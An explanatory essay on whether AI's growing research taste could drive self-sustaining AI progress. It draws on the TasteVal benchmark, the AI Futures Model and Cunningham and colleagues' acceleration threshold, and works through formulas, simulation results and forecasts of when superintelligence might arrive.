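TasteVal is the best evidence that AI is getting better at choosing experiments, but there are other signs. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic compared Claude's research decisions with those of human researchers. Claude Mythos Preview did better than the humans 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025. Chan and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks, in some cases more accurately than experts. But in TasteVal, people had already picked a problem with a clear measure of success. When Claude Opus 4.8 had to answer an open question, it dropped promising hypotheses after weak tests.

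Better choices should save computing time because experiments use so much of it. In 2024, about 90% of OpenAI's research computing went to experiments and only 10% to the final training of released models, according to an Epoch AI estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. How much computing good judgement can save depends on the problem. *Landscape Shrouded in Clouds*, a draft essay by Cunningham (2025), treats every possible design as a point on a landscape, where height shows how well the design works. A good researcher can skip most of the tests if the heights follow a pattern, but even a brilliant one has to test every design if the heights are random, because knowing about one design reveals nothing about its neighbours. TasteVal's problems clearly have some pattern, since the best models predict results much better than simple rules do. It is harder to know whether the same is true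 of training runs on thousands of chips.

Large laboratories run experiments in parallel, but this has limited benefit because doubling the number of chips allows more experiments per round without adding rounds of learning from the results. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) cites a report by Phil Trammell of Epoch AI, who argues that this kind of limit could delay runaway progress even after AI has taken over research.

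There is strong evidence that research progress leads to better AI. Better algorithms have cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, by a factor of about 700 in seven years. But some algorithms pay off only in large training runs. In an extreme case that Cunningham and colleagues describe, capability is

$$C = \min(A, T) \times T$$

where $A$ is the quality of the algorithms and $T$ is the computing used for training. Once $A$ exceeds $T$, better algorithms add nothing until the company buys more chips. Progress could also be narrow. AI might become much better at speeding up code and other work that a program can score, without becoming much better at work that is hard to score. This could keep the loop going for a while, since research on algorithms includes a lot of scorable work, but it would change the rest of the economy less.

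The claim that the loop strengthens is the least certain. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, so it evidently finds them useful. But later improvements tend to be harder to find, and the parts of research that AI can't speed up become bottlenecks. Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, argues that AI's effect depends on the share of research tasks it performs, how productive it is at them and how strong the bottlenecks are. If AI instantly does work that used to take 80% of a project's time, and the rest takes as long as before, the project goes five times faster. Further improvements to AI at that same work can't speed it up any more.

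### How the AI Futures Model uses research taste

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has built a simulation in which AI first automates coding and then research taste. Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues (2025) describe it in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*. Research taste multiplies the number of experiments that a company can run:

$$\text{research effort} = \text{research taste} \times \text{experiment throughput}$$

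A company's taste is the average over its researchers. It rises slowly while AI replaces only the weakest of them, then faster once everyone relies on the AI's judgement. Research effort $R$ raises software efficiency $S$, which measures how much capability a company gets from a given amount of training computing:

$$\frac{dS}{dt} = S^{1-\beta} R, \qquad E = C_{\text{train}} \times S$$

Here $\beta$ measures how much harder research becomes as software improves. $C_{\text{train}}$ is the compute used for training, and $E$ is effective compute, which combines chips and software. More effective compute produces a more capable AI with better research taste, which in turn feeds back into software research.

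Now suppose a company stops buying chips and its experiment throughput stays the same. If taste doubles $m$ times for every doubling of effective compute, taste is proportional to $S^m$, and the growth rate of software efficiency is

$$\frac{1}{S}\frac{dS}{dt} \propto S^{\,m-\beta}$$

If $m$ is greater than $\beta$, progress gets faster as software improves. Kokotajlo and colleagues call this a *taste-only singularity*, because better taste alone makes each doubling of research speed come sooner than the last, until progress reaches physical limits. If $\beta = 1$, each doubling of software efficiency raises the growth rate by about 15% when $m = 1.2$ and lowers it by about 13% when $m = 0.8$.

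A small change in how fast taste improves can therefore change the whole forecast. Before TasteVal, forecasters set that rate by judgement. Kokotajlo and colleagues acknowledge that data support only some of their parameters and that the rest are intuitive guesses. The parameter values Lifland chose in December 2025 gave a 38% chance of a taste-only singularity.

### What TasteVal's rate does to the forecast

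Both forecasts that Jaffe and Sherburn examined relate taste to general capability instead of calendar time. This makes sense because a speed-up in AI research would produce larger capability gains each month. Since GPT-5.2, the compute multiplier in TasteVal has doubled with every 4.6-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Daniel Kokotajlo's parameters from August 2026 imply a doubling about every 8 points. Jaffe and Sherburn ran the simulation 10,000 times with their own rate and his other parameters.

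| | Kokotajlo's rate | TasteVal's rate |
|---|---|---|
| ECI points per doubling of taste | about 8 | 4.6 |
| Chance of a taste-only singularity | 51% | 88% |
| Median arrival of superintelligence | 2030.5 | 2028.9 |
| Chance of superintelligence before 2030 | 46% | 69% |

Superintelligence here means AI that is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Its median arrival date moves from mid-2030 to late 2028. More chips and faster coding also drive progress in the simulation, so superintelligence doesn't require a taste-only singularity and arrives quickly in many runs without one.

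Jaffe and Sherburn call these results naive extrapolations and don't offer them as forecasts. The extrapolations assume that taste improves as fast in frontier research as on the study's eight single-GPU tasks, and that the rate since GPT-5.2 will continue throughout the extrapolated period. So far that rate has held for only about three doublings, or roughly 14 ECI points.

The most doubtful assumption in these forecasts is that the parts of research taste TasteVal doesn't measure, especially choosing which problems to solve, improve as fast as experimental taste. If anything, the evidence suggests they improve more slowly. Models' judgements of safety proposals showed no clear trend with release date, and in political economy, newer models improved less at picking questions than at designing studies.

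A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose problem selection and experimental taste contribute equally to research taste, and that problem selection doubles only every 16 ECI points, about the rate at which experimental taste improved before GPT-5.2. Research taste as a whole then doubles every

$$\frac{2}{1/4.6 + 1/16} \approx 7.1 \text{ points}$$

This is close to Kokotajlo's original figure, so most of the change in the forecast would disappear. The 16 points are invented, since nobody has measured how fast problem selection improves.

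The 95% interval for TasteVal's rate, 3.1 to 8.8 points per doubling, also includes Kokotajlo's 8, so TasteVal suggests that he may have set the rate too low but doesn't rule out his figure. The true rate could also be faster than 4.6 points. Jaffe and Sherburn point out that companies may not yet train models specifically for experimental taste, and progress could speed up if they start.

### When progress would sustain itself

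Cunningham and colleagues ask a simpler version of this question. They define a *self-sustaining acceleration* as one in which AI can keep speeding up AI progress without more human researchers or chips. Progress can be fast without meeting this condition, because companies keep adding both.

Their condition multiplies three quantities:

$$\underbrace{\frac{g_A}{g_R}}_{\text{return to research}} \times \underbrace{e}_{\text{effort gained per ECI point}} \times \underbrace{6.5}_{\text{ECI points gained from better algorithms}} > 1$$

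The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency, $g_A$, divided by the growth rate of research effort, $g_R$. Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency and effort have each roughly tripled every year, so the return is $\ln 3 / \ln 3 = 1$. The 6.5 comes from the relationship between training compute and ECI scores, and it means that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 ECI points ($6.5 \times \ln 2$). The missing quantity, $e$, is the proportional gain in research effort from one more ECI point. For the product of the return to research, 6.5 and $e$ to exceed 1, $e$ has to exceed $1/6.5$, or about 0.154.

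A one-point gain in ECI has to raise research productivity by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to raise Anthropic's research productivity by that much.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual gain from what engineers report. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI's benefit to engineers was not clearly above zero. In 2026, Anthropic engineers reported a fourfold gain in productivity from using Claude. This gives

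$$e \approx \frac{\ln 4}{16} = 0.087$$

or roughly 9% per point, well below the threshold.

Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that the fourfold figure is probably too high because it is self-reported. It also describes people's own work, which is only part of research. They cite an estimate that researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing a model. If labour accounts for a third of research effort, making it four times as productive multiplies total effort by $4^{1/3}$, or about 1.6, and $e$ falls to 0.03. This would help explain why Anthropic has found no sustained twofold acceleration in its overall progress even though its engineers feel four times as productive.

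But $e$ could be higher now than its average over the 16 points. If the first eight points had added nothing and the last eight had produced the whole fourfold gain, the recent value of $e$ would be 0.17, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think $e$ is rising, so they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

The threshold is uncertain too. Cunningham and colleagues list several published estimates of how fast algorithms improve, and each implies a different threshold if research effort still triples every year:

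| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Threshold for $e$ |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5x | 0.83 | 0.184 |
| 3x (their choice) | 1.00 | 0.154 |
| 3.5x | 1.14 | 0.135 |
| 10x | 2.10 | 0.073 |

With the highest estimate, which Anson Ho of Epoch AI published in 2026, even the 0.087 from engineers' reports would be enough. But research effort has probably grown faster than threefold since coding agents spread, which would push the threshold back up. In a METR note with the same title as the paper, Whitfill and Cunningham (2026) call the paper's calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They see several reasons why an acceleration might fade, but find none overwhelming.

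### Adding experimental taste to the condition

Cunningham and colleagues leave research taste for future work. In their calculation, a better AI helps only by getting more research work out of each unit of inference computing, the computing used to run the AI researchers. Jaffe and Sherburn add a second benefit, which is that better taste gets more progress out of each experiment. A doubling every 4.6 ECI points is equivalent to a gain of

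$$\frac{\ln 2}{4.6} = 0.151$$

per point in effective experimental computing. Only the share of research spending that goes to AI-directed experiments benefits from this gain. If $s_E$ is this share and $s_K$ is the share that pays for running AI researchers, then

$$e = \gamma\, s_K + 0.151\, s_E$$

where $\gamma$ is the gain in the AI researchers' work per ECI point. Cunningham and colleagues put $\gamma$ between 0.15 and 0.3, using older studies of how far extra computing can make up for a weaker model.

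The table works out some cases, with shares chosen for illustration. The threshold is 0.154.

| Spending on people | Spending on experiments | Spending on AI researchers | $\gamma$ | $e$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | All | None | – | 0.151 |
| None | Half | Half | 0.15 | 0.150 |
| None | Half | Half | 0.22 | 0.185 |
| A third | A third | A third | 0.22 | 0.124 |
| A third | A third | A third | 0.30 | 0.150 |

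Taste alone falls just short of the threshold, even if a company spends its whole budget on experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn find that progress in a fully automated laboratory sustains itself for almost any division of spending if $\gamma$ is above about 0.21, as it is in most of the estimated range.

The result depends on full automation because, in this calculation, better AI does not make spending on people more productive. If people still receive a third of the budget, the condition holds only in the upper half of the range for $\gamma$, and it never holds once experiments take more than about 30% of spending. Actual laboratories are probably closer to this case, since salaries have recently made up about a third of costs and experiments use most of the research computing.

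The new figure of 0.151 shouldn't simply be added to the earlier estimate of 0.09, because the engineers' reports cover everything Claude does for them, which may already include help with choosing experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn instead combine taste with $\gamma$, but this still assumes that $\gamma$ doesn't already include taste. It might, since more capable AI researchers may do better partly because they choose better experiments.

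This calculation also helps explain why the AI Futures Model is so sensitive. If all spending goes to experiments, the condition is essentially $m > \beta$. TasteVal's rate is 98% of the threshold (0.151 out of 0.154), while a doubling every 8 points is 56% of it. Kokotajlo's simulation gives a 51% chance of a singularity at the slower rate, so some of its other parameters must be more favourable to a singularity than those of Cunningham and colleagues.

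### Sixteenfold or 1.8-fold growth

TasteVal's two measures give very different impressions of the same models, especially when their recent doubling times are extended over a year or two:

| Doubling time | Growth in one year | Growth in two years |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 months (compute multiplier) | 16x | 256x |
| 14.6 months (performance multiplier) | 1.8x | 3.1x |

Uncertainty about the first rate also compounds. The 95% interval for its doubling time is 1.7 to 5.0 months, which corresponds to growth of between about 5x and 130x a year.

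The compute multiplier looks like the right measure for these forecasts because both forecasts treat taste as a multiplier on experiments. The performance multiplier measures results, so using it instead would confuse research outputs with inputs. But a compute multiplier also depends on how quickly extra compute improves results on the task used to measure it.

Suppose results improve as a fixed power $p$ of computing time. A model whose results are 1.8 times as good can then match the earlier results with computing time reduced by a factor of $1.8^{1/p}$. On TasteVal's tasks, the two growth rates are consistent if $p$ is about 0.2, so this improvement reduces the computing time needed by a factor of roughly 16. On a problem where results rise with the square root of computing time, $p$ is 0.5, and the same improvement reduces it by a factor of only about three.

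This difference directly affects the forecasts. At TasteVal's recent pace, a year corresponds to about 18 ECI points, so threefold annual growth would add about 0.06 per point to research effort, while sixteenfold growth would add 0.15. If extra computing helps more in frontier research than in TasteVal, the benchmark will overstate the value of better taste in frontier research, even if models improve their results just as quickly there.

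A forecaster would need to know how quickly extra experiments stop being worthwhile inside a large laboratory. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that an easy way to find out is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the computing, twice the researchers, or both.

### When the easy improvements run out

In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) question whether small gains can keep the loop going at all. They compare possible improvements to apples on a tree. People can reach every apple, but slowly. AI agents pick quickly and cheaply but can reach only the lower branches. If agents can reach a share $\lambda$ of the apples, the share left on the tree is

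$$\underbrace{\lambda e^{-r_H x_H - r_A x_A}}_{\text{low apples}} + \underbrace{(1-\lambda)\, e^{-r_H x_H}}_{\text{high apples}}$$

where $x_H$ and $x_A$ are spending on people and agents, and $r_H$ and $r_A$ are how fast each finds apples per dollar.

Suppose agents can reach 40% of the apples and find them ten times as fast per dollar as people. A company should then spend on agents first and switch to people once the agents have picked five-sixths of the apples they can reach, which is 33% of all the apples. Spending the same amount on agents again would pick only another 6% of the total. An agent may therefore be able to do a week's worth of a researcher's work on a problem but not a second week's worth. Cunningham and Shetty estimate that in early 2026 agents could advance a well-studied problem by as much as a person would in somewhere between a week and a month.

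In the usual forecasting models, better AI permanently raises the rate of progress. In Cunningham and Shetty's model, each new generation of AI produces a one-time jump, and then progress returns to the speed at which people find the harder improvements. They argue that the AI Futures Model can't reproduce this pattern because it describes all past progress with a single number. That number would be the same for two equally efficient pieces of software, even if agents had already found all the easy improvements in one and none in the other.

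The apple-picking model also allows for runaway progress if the apples that agents pick make the next generation taller. The outcome then depends on how densely apples grow just above the agents' current reach. Suppose a new generation can reach 5 centimetres higher. If the apples in that strip add 4 centimetres to the next generation, and each later gain is also 80% of the one before, the agents grow 25 centimetres in total and then stop. If each gain is instead 20% larger than the one before, growth speeds up until the apples become sparser. Cunningham and Shetty describe this part of the model as a proof of concept, and nobody has measured how densely the apples grow.

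Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher, had an agent try about 700 changes to his code for training a small language model. In two days it found about 20 that helped, and together they cut training time by about 11%. Karpathy hadn't found these changes himself, but he didn't consider them groundbreaking. TasteVal's human and AI researchers also succeeded without inventing a new component.

Gains also depend on how much a problem has already been worked on. Every TasteVal run begins with a new problem, so many easy improvements are available, while few were left for METR's agents in the nanoGPT speedrun. Frontier laboratories have also been improving their training code for years, so TasteVal's compute multipliers may overstate how much compute the same models could save there.

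On the other hand, agents have found improvements even in heavily optimised software. Google's AlphaEvolve made an important part of the code used to train Gemini run 23% faster. Cunningham and Shetty acknowledge that their apple-picking model ignores how a deep discovery by a person can create many small improvements for agents to find. TasteVal's steady growth doesn't count against the model, because frequent releases would make separate jumps look like a smooth line. A better test would be to run the same agent repeatedly on code it had already improved and see how quickly its gains shrink.

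### Other forecasts

Forecasters who use different methods disagree widely, partly because they are predicting different events. In August 2025, METR published a survey about whether growth in effective compute would triple in speed by 2029. The median probability was 20% among experts and 8% among superforecasters, who have strong records of predicting events. These answers came before the faster growth that TasteVal found. In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that an AI system would be able to build its own successor without help by the end of 2028.

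Thomas Kwa of METR simplified the AI Futures Model to eight parameters in February 2026. According to METR's *Notes*, his version predicts that AI will automate 99% of AI research and development in about 2032. This is later than both median dates for superintelligence in Jaffe and Sherburn's comparison, although automated research is usually expected to come first.
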